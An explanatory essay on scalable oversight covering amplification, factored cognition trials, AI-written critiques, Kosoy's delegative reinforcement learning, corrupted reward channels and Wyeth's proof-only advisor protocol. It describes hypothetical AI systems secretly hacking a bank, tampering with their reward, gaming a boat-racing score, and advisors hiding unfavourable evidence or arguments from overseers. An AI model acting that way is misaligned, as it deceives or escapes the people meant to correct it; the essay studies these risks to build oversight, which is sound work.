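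The group can misbehave even when every member is sensible. Suppose one person answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "Which action best achieves that?" If the first answer is slightly wrong, the best action might include preventing the user from correcting the mistake. Christiano recommends asking instead what to do given the group's best guess about the user's wishes, which leaves the group a reason to keep the user in control. The people who split the questions need to understand a subtle problem in AI safety to see why this wording matters. Christiano later wrote that splitting questions this way couldn't provide security on its own, although he still considered the basic approach plausible.

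### What the restricted overseer loses

Splitting a question can lose the knowledge needed to answer it. Dai gave the example of a good translator, who can turn a French sentence into English but can't fully explain how, because much of the skill is available only when they read the whole sentence. If the sentence is split so that different people see different words, they may end up just looking those words up in a dictionary.

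Christiano accepted this drawback and proposed to keep splitting tasks, which in effect replaces the original person with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions.

Dai argued that the loss would extend well beyond translation. People also rely on knowledge they can't put into words when they notice that a request is ambiguous, work out what someone would object to, or weigh an instruction against the wider interests of the person who gave it. An overseer without this knowledge would take requests too literally and not realise it. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI system to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user considers this wrong.

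Christiano replied that the group could recover lost skills by learning from the outside world, for instance from books or human experts. It would need only to be *universal*, meaning that enough restricted overseers working together could eventually reason about anything, given the necessary information. He thought a reasonably competent system would avoid hacking the bank. More importantly, he saw such a hack as a mistake of competence, different from trying to escape correction. If the system honestly tries to keep people informed and in control, they can correct its mistakes.

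Dai thought the same dilemma would arise when the group consults experts, because large questions might manipulate the experts and small ones wouldn't draw out what they know. Dai also asked what the restricted overseers were contributing if the system had to learn everything important elsewhere. Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive. Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding about what he meant by a system that stays open to correction.

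Participants still disagreed substantially about how often a well-meaning system would make a subtle but catastrophic mistake. Christiano thought such mistakes would be quite rare. Another participant expected them to be common in open-ended work, because so much of what people know about their own goals is hard to communicate. The participant compared this to a company founder who can't explain to an outsider what the next chief executive needs to understand.

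Christiano's reply works best when people can recognise mistakes after they happen. It is less convincing when the problem is beyond human comprehension, because an honest system could tell the user everything it knows and both could still miss the problem.

Language models have since made literal-mindedness much less of a practical worry, because they pick up a great deal of unspoken knowledge from ordinary text and usually handle ambiguous requests well. But the security argument depended on building the system's behaviour out of small, safe human judgements, so it doesn't apply to a model that gets its understanding of people from pre-training.

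### What happens when people try it

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people can solve a hard problem by dividing it among workers who each see only a small part. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran early trials of this with human participants. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to summarising books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries until it had covered all of it, and people could judge each step without reading the whole book. Xu and colleagues call this an early success on a realistic task.

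Books suit the method because a summary mostly needs the main events. The first round of summaries may leave out a detail in chapter 2 that becomes important only in chapter 30, because nobody has a reason to keep it yet. Summaries of a large program could likewise leave out two harmless-looking lines that are dangerous together.

Xu and colleagues tried a more recent version in their 2026 study. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine sub-questions on average and answered them. It passed the ones it was unsure about to a person, who could also change its other answers, and then put everything together. The researchers used this only on the questions where the model was least confident. Compared with people working without help, accuracy changed as follows:

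| Type of question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Long stories | +25 points |
| Very hard questions from many academic fields | +18 points |
| Facts that people can look up | +10 points |
| Spotting deception | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 points |

Each of these figures comes from at most about 30 questions, so the exact sizes don't mean much. The model gave people only 0.5% of the sub-questions about stories, so the largest gain in the table probably came from the model's own answers rather than from better human judgement.

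The failure on deception is the most informative result. Participants had to judge whether an AI system in a conversation was acting suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini broke down the topic of the conversation instead of that question. If the conversation was about gardening, participants got sub-questions about gardening. They could have answered every one correctly without anyone considering whether the system was being deceptive.

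In Shi and colleagues' adaptation of the method, Gemini explained how each sub-question related to the overall task. Raters' overall accuracy rose by two points, but, as with Sonnet's help, they corrected fewer of the model's errors (21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help). They were also less accurate at recognising unsafe plans for AI agents when the plans were written out in detail (84.9% with help, compared with 89.7% without).

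The way people used the tool may help explain this. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the sub-answers in advance, and in most sessions the person had none left to answer. The raters mainly reviewed the model's work and had little chance to add independent judgement.

People may find it easier to choose between options than to answer technical sub-questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), an AI system breaks a large task into a tree of small decisions, and users select or rank the options for each. The system carries their preferences forward, so they don't need to understand the whole task. This seems a sensible way for non-experts to express what they want, but it won't tell them whether an option they like has a technical flaw.

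### AI-written critiques

Helpers can also write critiques, which spare people the work of finding flaws. OpenAI researchers trained models to point out errors in summaries and later in code. People still have to decide whether each criticism is right.

The 2018 DeepMind agenda described an AI system that would review research papers written by another AI system. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a major artificial intelligence conference. A survey drew 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and organisers, who preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The system was also much better at catching deliberately inserted errors than the underlying language model alone.

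Respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, misread some equations and tables, and had trouble separating important problems from minor ones. Length is easy to fix, but poor prioritization is more serious for oversight, because readers may overlook the one problem that should stop a release when a critique also lists forty small ones.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Only one reviewer, an AI, questioned a paper that said a device had no protective layer but also said it had a protective coating. Another AI reviewer noticed that numbers in the wrong order had produced a physiologically impossible value. AI criticism is well suited to finding such errors because an expert can confirm them quickly.

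Other criticisms require more judgement. An expert commenting on one AI review pointed out that the paper might aim to approach a certain level of accuracy with less computation, not to exceed it. A reader who didn't know the field could easily have accepted that the paper had failed.

Critiques can also make people agree too much. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper, it's impossible to tell which ratings were better or how much the critique influenced them. But an organiser who saw the closer scores might take them for four independent opinions, even though all four people had read the same critique.

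### Sub-questions that still need judgement

Amplification assumes that splitting hard questions eventually produces ones a person can answer reliably. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this will happen in AI safety research, which they consider full of tasks people can't supervise well.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new AI agent is scheming. One sub-question might be how well results from an experiment on a weaker model with a deliberately planted flaw apply to the new agent. Experts could agree on every detail of the experiment and still disagree about how well its results apply. If they overestimate this, they can invalidate any safety assessment that relies on their judgement.

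Splitting the question further may not help. Researchers could compare the two systems' size, training and behaviour, but someone would still have to decide which similarities matter. Bowkis and colleagues accept that the method is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often that is true in alignment research an open question.

### Evidence that doesn't combine simply

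Even perfect answers to the sub-questions may not determine the answer to the original one. Each of the 125 sub-questions had a 99% chance of being answered correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the answers are right is 28%. If the errors always occur together, it is 99%. If one or two answers are wrong every time, but which ones varies, it is zero. All three cases fit the same 125 probabilities, so the person combining them also has to know how the errors are related.

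Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers on whether the next AI agent is scheming. All ten assume the *persona selection model*, a theory that explains a model's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If the theory is wrong for the new agent, all ten could be misleading at once, like the earlier example of ten studies with a shared false assumption.

A helper who checks one paper can honestly report that it is sound, given its assumptions. The person at the top may read ten such reports without learning that all ten papers depend on the same theory. The work was divided so that each helper would see only a small piece, which was supposed to protect them from manipulation, but this also makes the connection harder to notice.

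Adding a sub-question about what the papers have in common should reveal obvious links, such as a shared measuring technique, but it won't reveal an assumption so familiar that nobody thinks of it as one. Comparing the papers two at a time may also miss links, since a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. The links can change, too. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out may become unreliable at once.

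Debate has a related weakness because it usually treats an argument as a chain of deductions. Prover-estimator debate allows for linked errors, but only in stable arguments.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss several ways to reduce the problem. Researchers could explicitly map how the pieces of evidence depend on one another, as some engineers already do in safety cases. They could also ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but they would then have to trust its choice.

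A more ambitious proposal is to have an agent carry out a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Reviewers would have far less to read and could examine these studies closely. A second agent would test whether the studies captured enough by trying to predict the conclusions of the original research from them. But if the original papers all rest on the same false assumption, the second agent could predict their conclusions perfectly from new studies that are also wrong.

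## Agents that ask a human advisor and avoid states where the advisor fails

Debate and amplification are meant to bring hard questions within reach of human judgement. An AI agent could instead learn which situations a person can judge well and stay within them. Vanessa Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* is a mathematical model of such an agent. Kosoy proved that the agent does almost as well as possible while rarely asking for help, but the proof relies on strong assumptions about the human advisor.

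### Why a learner needs help

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions and seeing what reward follows. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example where this fails. The agent starts in a state where action *a* earns 1 point every time. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a second state, called a trap, and earns nothing from then on, whatever it does.

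A second environment is identical except that *a* leads to the trap and *b* earns the points. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no evidence for either action until it takes one. Whichever it tries, it loses everything in one of the two environments, and a cleverer algorithm wouldn't change that.

Most mathematical guarantees in reinforcement learning assume either that there are no traps or that time is divided into episodes, with lasting damage from earlier episodes left uncounted. Algorithms designed for these settings often explore at random, so they eventually fall into every trap they come across. That is acceptable in a video game, but not when an agent steers a spacecraft or operates on a patient.

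The agent therefore needs some knowledge before it acts. People often have that knowledge but can't write it down completely, so Kosoy lets the agent ask them.

### How delegation works

At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to a human advisor, whose action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees what the advisor did and what happened next. In the two-state example, one delegation is enough, because an advisor who knows which action leads to the trap will take the other one.

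The advisor doesn't have to be very good at the task. Kosoy calls an advisor *ε-sane* if two things are true in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, which means never entering a trap.
- The advisor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than ε.

The number ε can be small. A discussion under *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a post about an earlier version of the model, considers an environment with three actions. One leads to a trap, one earns nothing and one earns a point. An advisor who avoids the trap but otherwise picks at random earns only half the available points, and so would an agent that always delegated. But an agent that watches the advisor for a while can learn which action earns the point and take it every time.

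The agent starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It considers them equally likely at first. It then works like this:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely each one now seems, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in this state, according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it acts. Otherwise, it delegates.
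3. It updates the probabilities using what happened and, if it delegated, what the advisor did.
4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold, η. If it drops the one it was following, it takes actions that pass the check until the period ends, and delegates if there are none.
5. It picks a new hypothesis and repeats the process.

The check in step 2 keeps the agent safe. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. If the advisor might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, and the true hypothesis is among them, the agent can safely take that action. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take it in that state, because it can use the hypotheses to generalise from other states.

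The agent drops far-fetched hypotheses because it might never stop asking the advisor if it kept them all. But it may drop the true hypothesis by mistake, with a probability of at most η(N − 1), and the check then no longer protects the agent.

### What the proof guarantees

*Regret* is the difference between what the best possible plan would earn and what the agent earns. Kosoy multiplies a reward $n$ steps in the future by $\gamma^n$, where the discount γ is slightly below 1, and scales the total so that it lies between 0 and 1. The agent's planning horizon is then roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. As γ approaches 1,

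$$\text{regret} \propto (1-\gamma)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{delegations} \propto (1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$$

These are upper bounds. If one ignores the constants, they give the following figures:

| $1-\gamma$ | Planning horizon | Regret | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 10 thousand steps | 0.1 | 10 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 100 million steps | 0.01 | 100 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 1 trillion steps | 0.001 | 1,000 |

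An agent with a longer horizon asks more questions in total, but on a much smaller share of its steps. A hundred questions in 100 million steps would be much less of a burden than the permission prompts today's agents produce.

Unfortunately, the constants are large. The full bound on regret is a fixed number times

$$\left(N^6 \ln N \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + |A|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

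where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{t}$ measures how much an ordinary, repairable mistake can cost, in steps' worth of reward. Suppose there are only 10 hypotheses and 10 actions, the advisor finds the best action at least one time in ten, and a repairable mistake costs up to nine steps' worth of reward. Even if the fixed number is 1, the bound for a horizon of 100 million steps is about 1.5. Regret can't exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take a horizon of about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps, or some 1.5 million years at a thousand steps a second. The corresponding figure for delegations over 100 million steps rises from 100 to about 56,000.

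The agent could do far better in practice than these bounds suggest, because they cover the worst case and Kosoy didn't try to make them as tight as possible. The result shows that an agent can learn safely with occasional help, but it doesn't show that 100 questions would be enough for any real task.

### States where the advisor stops being reliable

So far, we have assumed that the advisor is sane in every state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxes this assumption by adding corrupt states, in which the reward signal is unreliable and the advisor may behave arbitrarily. The advisor might have been manipulated or replaced, or the agent might have tampered with its reward channel.

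The advisor now has to be sane only in uncorrupt states, but in those states it must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt one. The agent starts in an uncorrupt state, and at least one very good course of action must stay within uncorrupt states. The hypotheses must also agree on the reward in any state they agree is uncorrupt.

The algorithm needs only a small change. In each hypothesis, the agent replaces all the corrupt states with a single inescapable state that gives no reward. Corruption then becomes another kind of trap, and the agent learns to avoid it by noticing where the advisor doesn't go. Regret still shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. According to MIRI, the same protection covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

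This formalizes a critical failure of judgement. The uncorrupt states correspond to the comprehensible region, and a confident but disastrous verdict is one the advisor gives outside that region. The agent doesn't have to detect that the advisor has failed or ask how sure the advisor feels, which is an advantage because people often stay confident when their judgement fails. The agent relies on which states the advisor enters, so nobody has to specify the region's boundary in advance.

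But the advisor must never cross a boundary that nobody can see. People may manage this in much of everyday life because they stick to familiar tools and routines, even without knowing exactly where their understanding ends. The designers of Castle Bravo, however, misunderstood their bomb and fired it anyway, so they wouldn't count as sane advisors. An agent that learned from them could have learned that firing it was safe.

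Rohin Shah, who had questioned Dai's comparison of people with image classifiers, wondered whether traps were the right concern. He thought an AI system was very unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about one that did so on purpose. Kosoy replied that, in a sense, most deliberate catastrophes also come from ignorance. Kosoy's example was an agent that tampers with its own reward because it is wrong about which rewards count.

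Kosoy applied the same reasoning to a hypothesis that predicts correctly for a long time and then makes a false prediction that would lead the agent into disaster. At that point, it disagrees with the true hypothesis about which action is safe, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor's choice then counts as evidence against the false hypothesis. This works only if the agent is still considering the true hypothesis and the advisor makes a sane choice at that moment.

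### Visiting corrupt states to find out which they are

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies unreliable rewards without an advisor who can avoid them. It describes a boat-racing game in which an agent scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The agent observed a high reward, but the reward its designers intended was zero.

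They proved that if any reward might be wrong in any way, every agent's regret is at least half the worst possible. Even an agent that tries to maximise the true reward can do almost as badly as possible when only a few states are corrupt, because it may be unable to tell which ones.

The agent can do better if it learns about each state from several others. Suppose it knows that at most one of two states gives corrupt information, and both states indicate that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so both values must be right. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns about each state only while in it, so it couldn't rule out that one of the two rewards was false.

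Everitt and colleagues also tested *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among the options whose observed reward is above a threshold instead of taking the highest. In a small grid world, one tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.01. With one choice of threshold, a quantilising agent observed about the same reward but earned a true reward of 0.77.

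However, their guarantee for quantilisation assumes that the agent can never get stuck, and the agent visits every state at least once before choosing. This is acceptable if a corrupt state only gives a false reading, but not if visiting it does permanent damage. Kosoy's agent can avoid such states without visiting them, but it needs an advisor who already avoids them.

Checking sources of information against each other also fails if they are all wrong in the same way. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can't tell a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

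### An advisor who doesn't understand nuclear reactors

A commenter asked Kosoy why anyone should expect the advisor to avoid catastrophes once the AI system starts changing the world. A person who behaves sensibly when left alone may not know how to act safely in the middle of the system's plan. For example, if the system is halfway through a plan to build a nuclear reactor and delegates the next step to someone who doesn't understand reactors, that person won't know which valve is safe to open.

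Kosoy agreed that this was a problem and suggested that the advisor keep a diary, writing down the reasoning behind each complicated plan before acting on it. The diary would be part of the environment that the agent learns about. A sensible advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works. The agent may do only what the advisor might do, so it would also have to write an explanation before building a reactor.

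The commenter thought this amounted to making the AI system transparent, which was already a well-known goal. Kosoy said the interesting part was that the agent would pick up transparency from the advisor's habits, so designers wouldn't have to add it with a separate technique.

Shah raised a similar case, in which the agent has built a complicated gadget and the advisor doesn't realise it is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that the advisor wouldn't do something weird and complicated without understanding it, so the agent couldn't either. The agent would also be limited to explanations the advisor could have produced, which gives some protection against manipulation. But Kosoy didn't think this was enough, because the agent could write down every argument the advisor might come up with for a plan and leave out all the arguments against it.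 Kosoy hoped a method based on debate would help.

The diary is a good answer for an advisor who knows when an explanation makes no sense. It is less convincing for one who reads a fluent but wrong explanation of a reactor and feels they understand it. Such an advisor might build the reactor, which would break the assumption of sanity. The diary therefore relies on people being able to judge an explanation of a reactor instead of the reactor itself. That is often easier, but people have had mixed results in the experiments on debate and AI assistance.

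Shah also asked whether the method was any safer than having a person review everything the agent does. Kosoy said the current version was more or less a way to get the benefits of such a review with far fewer questions, provided the reviewer was conservative.

A reviewer may reject an unusual proposal such as AlphaGo's move 37, but Kosoy's agent can learn such a move if it believes that the advisor *might* make it. Even a chance of 1 in 10,000, AlphaGo's estimate for a human player, would be enough. However, the agent would need to learn from the advisor for longer. With 10 actions to choose from, lowering ε from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 raises the bound on delegations about a hundredfold.

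### Starting with the right hypotheses

The guarantee holds only if one of the agent's hypotheses is true and describes the advisor correctly. Shah thought that finding the right set of hypotheses might be the main difficulty. If what happens contradicts every hypothesis, Kosoy allows the algorithm to do anything, such as going back to its original beliefs, but the proof does not establish whether that would be safe.

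Kosoy answered that any highly capable AI system needs a very broad set of hypotheses anyway, with simpler ones treated as more likely. A system clever enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe would need good models of people, so modelling the advisor as well shouldn't be much harder. Shah wasn't persuaded. He suspected that many more hypotheses lead to capable behaviour than to behaviour that is both capable and safe, and he doubted that developers would use an explicit list of hypotheses at all.

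Kosoy thought it didn't matter whether the list was explicit, since the mathematics describes what an algorithm achieves and not how engineers build it. That is a fair reply to the second point. But a broad set of hypotheses makes the existing guarantee much weaker, because the bound on regret grows at least as fast as $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, that factor alone is a billion. Kosoy expected to replace this factor with a measure that can stay small even when the list is long.

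### Catastrophes the advisor can't prevent

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes its requirements as unrealistic for humans in the real world. The advisor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe, but Kosoy ultimately wanted AI systems that could prevent catastrophes people can't.

But inaction can also destroy long-term value. Suppose a dangerous AI system built by someone else might escape on any given day. Every day of delay adds to the risk of permanent loss, so a sane advisor would already have to be taking the best possible steps to stop it, and an advisor who could do that wouldn't need the agent's help.

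*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, a post from November 2017, therefore divides the uncorrupt states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is looming. The advisor still has to be sane in safe states, but in dangerous states may make mistakes that lose long-term value, as long as the chance of such a mistake at each step is small.

The post's example resembles a search for the code that disarms a bomb. The code is a string of $n$ zeros and ones, and the bomb may go off at any step. The advisor adds and deletes digits at random. Once a code is complete, the advisor usually rejects it if it is wrong and sometimes accepts it if it is right.

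With 30 digits, there are about a billion possible codes. If the chance of an explosion at each step is $1/n^5$, or about 1 in 24 million, an advisor who wanders among the codes will almost certainly not find the right one before the explosion. Someone who knew the code could enter it with a risk of about one in a million. The agent combines its hypotheses about the code with the advisor's ability to recognise the right one. As the code gets longer, the agent's chance of failure approaches zero, while the advisor's approaches 100%.

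This result is attractive because the agent succeeds where its advisor fails. But the bound on the agent's chance of failure shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it requires a code sixteen times longer. The example also depends on the advisor recognising a good plan, since an advisor who confidently accepted wrong codes would set off the bomb. Kosoy compares the example to Christiano's idea of an agent that does what its overseer would approve of.

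The advisor must also remain sane once the danger has passed. The agent must be able to reach a state of the world that the advisor would endorse and that contains no further catastrophe the advisor could not prevent. Kosoy thought this was reasonably realistic.

### Staying close to what the advisor would do

Corruption in these models is all or nothing, but real advisors may lose their judgement gradually. Kosoy hoped to replace the sharp boundary with a limit on how far the agent's behaviour could depart from the advisor's. For example, the agent might be barred from making any course of events more than ten times as likely as it would be with the advisor in charge. If the advisor would cause a disaster one time in a million, the agent would cause it at most one time in 100,000. Kosoy described the goal as an agent that does what the advisor would do on their "best day".

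RLHF already places a limit of this general kind on today's language models by penalising them for drifting from the starting model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that such a penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when it keeps the agent close to a learned prediction of a trusted person's behaviour rather than to the behaviour itself. Their result concerns an average measure of difference, whereas Kosoy had in mind a stricter measure and an agent that delegates when it is unsure. The result is still a warning for the softer version, because an agent can know its advisor only through a model.

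### Where the research stands

Kosoy now works at the Technion in Haifa and at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which is trying to build a mathematical theory of agents. Kosoy's funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes a team of two, Kosoy and Alex Appel, which had spent about $400,000 in the past year. They wanted to hire a third researcher, but the request raised no money. The research agenda still includes traps, as part of planned work on agents that reason about their own thinking.

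Much of the recent published work is about finding the right hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that a learner's list of hypotheses usually can't include a complete description of its environment if the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner. In their approach, each hypothesis is a partial description of the environment, and the learner prepares for the worst case that description allows.

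For example, suppose one slot machine pays between 0.4 and 0.9 points on average and another pays between 0.5 and 0.6, and an adversary can choose any average in those ranges on each round. A player who knew the ranges could guarantee an average of at least 0.5 by using the second machine. The learner doesn't know the ranges, but tries to do about as well as that player.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives guarantees for this kind of learning, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares such agents with conventional ones. Kosoy and Pathak found an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time for one class of problems. Its total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so it loses about 1,000 points in a million rounds, ignoring constants. They also proved that several slightly more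 general problems are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them probably doesn't exist.

They call the work "a small step" towards solving alignment. It addresses a gap in the earlier theory, since no list of hypotheses is likely to contain a complete description of the world and the people in it. But a slot machine player starts every round afresh and can't do anything irreversible, so the new algorithm doesn't deal with traps or include an advisor.

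## AI advisors limited in ability and in what they may say

In Kosoy's model, a person advises an AI agent. Cole Wyeth's 2025 proposal, developed with the researcher Abram Demski, reverses the roles. An AI system gives the advice and a person decides what to do with it. Wyeth thinks it would be dangerous to let people read whatever a superintelligent system writes, so he wants an advisor only slightly smarter than the person, and strict rules about which advice the person may use.

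### A chain of slightly smarter advisors

The plan works like this:

1. It starts with a person whose values are good enough to build on. Wyeth calls this person the principal.
2. Developers train an AI advisor that is slightly smarter than the principal.
3. The principal consults the advisor through a *protocol*, a set of rules about what to ask and which answers to use. A mathematical argument should show that advice used under these rules won't leave the principal worse off on average.
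4. Developers reward the advisor for giving advice that the principal can use under the rules.
5. They record what the principal and advisor do together, and train a new model to imitate the pair.
6. The new model becomes the principal, gets a slightly smarter advisor of its own, and the process repeats.

This looks a lot like iterated amplification, but the extra ability comes from the advisor rather than from many copies of a model working together. Developers could train the advisor by any method that works, as long as they stop before it gets too far ahead.

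Wyeth bases his case for a small gap in ability on the intuition that he could safely take advice from someone as clever as himself who thinks one and a half times as fast. He reasons that checking an idea is usually easier than having it, and that he could ignore anything he couldn't check. However, Recchia and colleagues found that freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after trying to check them, so a protocol has to do more than tell people to be careful.

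Each advisor can also help prepare for the next, smarter one. It could look for security holes in the software the principal will use to consult that advisor, or give the principal practice. Even so, Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% if everyone carried out the plan correctly.

### When the advisor chooses the evidence

Wyeth uses two gambles to show what a protocol might look like. Both depend on a *one-way function*, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. It is, in effect, a way of scrambling numbers.

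A person can take $6 or play a game. The game picks one of ten scrambled numbers at random, unscrambles it, and pays $10 if a particular binary digit of the result is 1. The person can't unscramble the numbers, but can check someone else's answer by scrambling it again. Without help, the person can only give each number an even chance of winning, so the game is worth $5 to them and they should take the $6.

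Now an advisor unscrambles seven of the numbers, and all seven win. The game is worth at least $7 even if the other three lose, so the person should play, whatever the advisor is trying to achieve.

Suppose the advisor shows only five winners. If half of the other five also win, the game is worth $7.50. But the advisor may have unscrambled all ten numbers and kept quiet about the losers, in which case the game is worth only $5.

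The person has reason to be wary even without assuming the worst. An advisor that can unscramble all ten numbers will find at least five winners 62% of the time. If it shows five winners whenever it can, the game is worth $5.99 on average when it does, a cent less than the sure payment.

In the other gamble, five of the numbers are moderately hard to unscramble and the other five are so hard that the advisor can't do it either. The advisor shows that all five of the easier numbers win. It couldn't have known anything about the harder ones, so they still have an even chance of winning, and the game is worth

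$$\frac{5}{10} \times 10 + \frac{5}{10} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 10 = 7.50$$

dollars. The person should play.

| What the advisor shows | What the person assumes about the rest | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half of them win | $5.00 |
| Seven winners | All three lose | $7.00 |
| Five winners | All five lose | $5.00 |
| Five winners | The advisor shows five whenever it can | $5.99 |
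| Five winners | The advisor couldn't unscramble them | $7.50 |

Wyeth calls this strategy *cryptographic pessimism*. The person assumes the worst about anything the advisor could have worked out and hidden, and uses ordinary probabilities for things the advisor couldn't have known.

The same rule would be useful in ordinary oversight. If an AI advisor recommends releasing a new model and cites five safety tests the model passed, a careful overseer would ask how many other tests the advisor could have run, and count each missing result as a failure. The rule is harder to apply here because an overseer rarely has a complete list of what the advisor could have mentioned, whereas the person in the gamble knows there are exactly ten numbers.

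### An advisor that can only prove things

In the strictest version of the plan, the advisor can't write to the person at all. The person writes a mathematical statement and the advisor tries to produce a formal proof or disproof of it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. Software checks the advisor's proof, discards it and shows the person only whether it was valid.

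If the statement is true, the advisor can either prove it or fail to, so each answer gives it one bit of influence over the person. A hundred questions give it a hundred bits, while a page of ordinary English contains a few thousand. Wyeth thinks an advisor would have to be vastly smarter than the person to do harm with so few bits. An advisor that could choose which statements to prove would have much more influence, so he would allow that only later, and only with a good theoretical reason.

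The advisor can still mislead by staying silent. Suppose someone asks for proofs that several computer systems are secure, and the advisor proves it only for the one whose weakness the formal statement doesn't cover. Wyeth suggests asking for a carefully chosen sequence of proofs, to give the advisor fewer opportunities to do this. He also points out that an advisor trained to produce as many usable proofs as possible loses reward whenever it holds one back. But that helps only if training produces an advisor that tries its best, and he admits it might not.

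The checking software has to be secure too, because it processes what the advisor wrote even if no person reads it. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says Anthropic asked him to look at 13 million lines of proof that its model had written. He ran them in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, has also had a bug that affected the soundness of its checks.

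### Trusting a proof that nobody understands

People already rely on AI systems in roughly this way in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that Lean had certified the proof, but that apparently no human had yet understood it or almost any of the other proofs released with it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture, said the paper felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

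A referee who had only the paper might have rejected it or spent months on it. The certificate gave mathematicians good reason to believe the theorem immediately, even though the system that proved it was much better than they were at this problem. Proof-only advice can therefore work across a much larger gap in ability than Wyeth's plan allows.

People can come to understand an AI system's proof later. After an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, Blanc, Docter and colleagues worked through the argument and explained it for other researchers in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026). Until someone does this, belief in a result rests on the software. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) accepts results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Lean is an unusually good authority because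 anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check.

But the software checks only the formal statement, and a person still has to judge whether that statement says what they meant. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \geq 3$$

Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. An advisor could correctly disprove that statement, and someone who hadn't noticed the omission would conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

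An expert would spot this mistake at a glance, but other statements are much harder to check. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that they define all the exceptional groups correctly. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is decent evidence for a theorem mathematicians already believed, since a badly wrong version would probably be unprovable, but it would be much weaker for a new claim nobody had expectations about.

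People can also misread what a certificate covers. OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its October papers, and in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Xena notes that OpenAI never claimed it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's formal proof of a result about fluid flow doesn't follow the written proof. The check is therefore little evidence that the written argument is sound. Someone who learns that a theorem is true still has to judge the advisor's written explanation of why.

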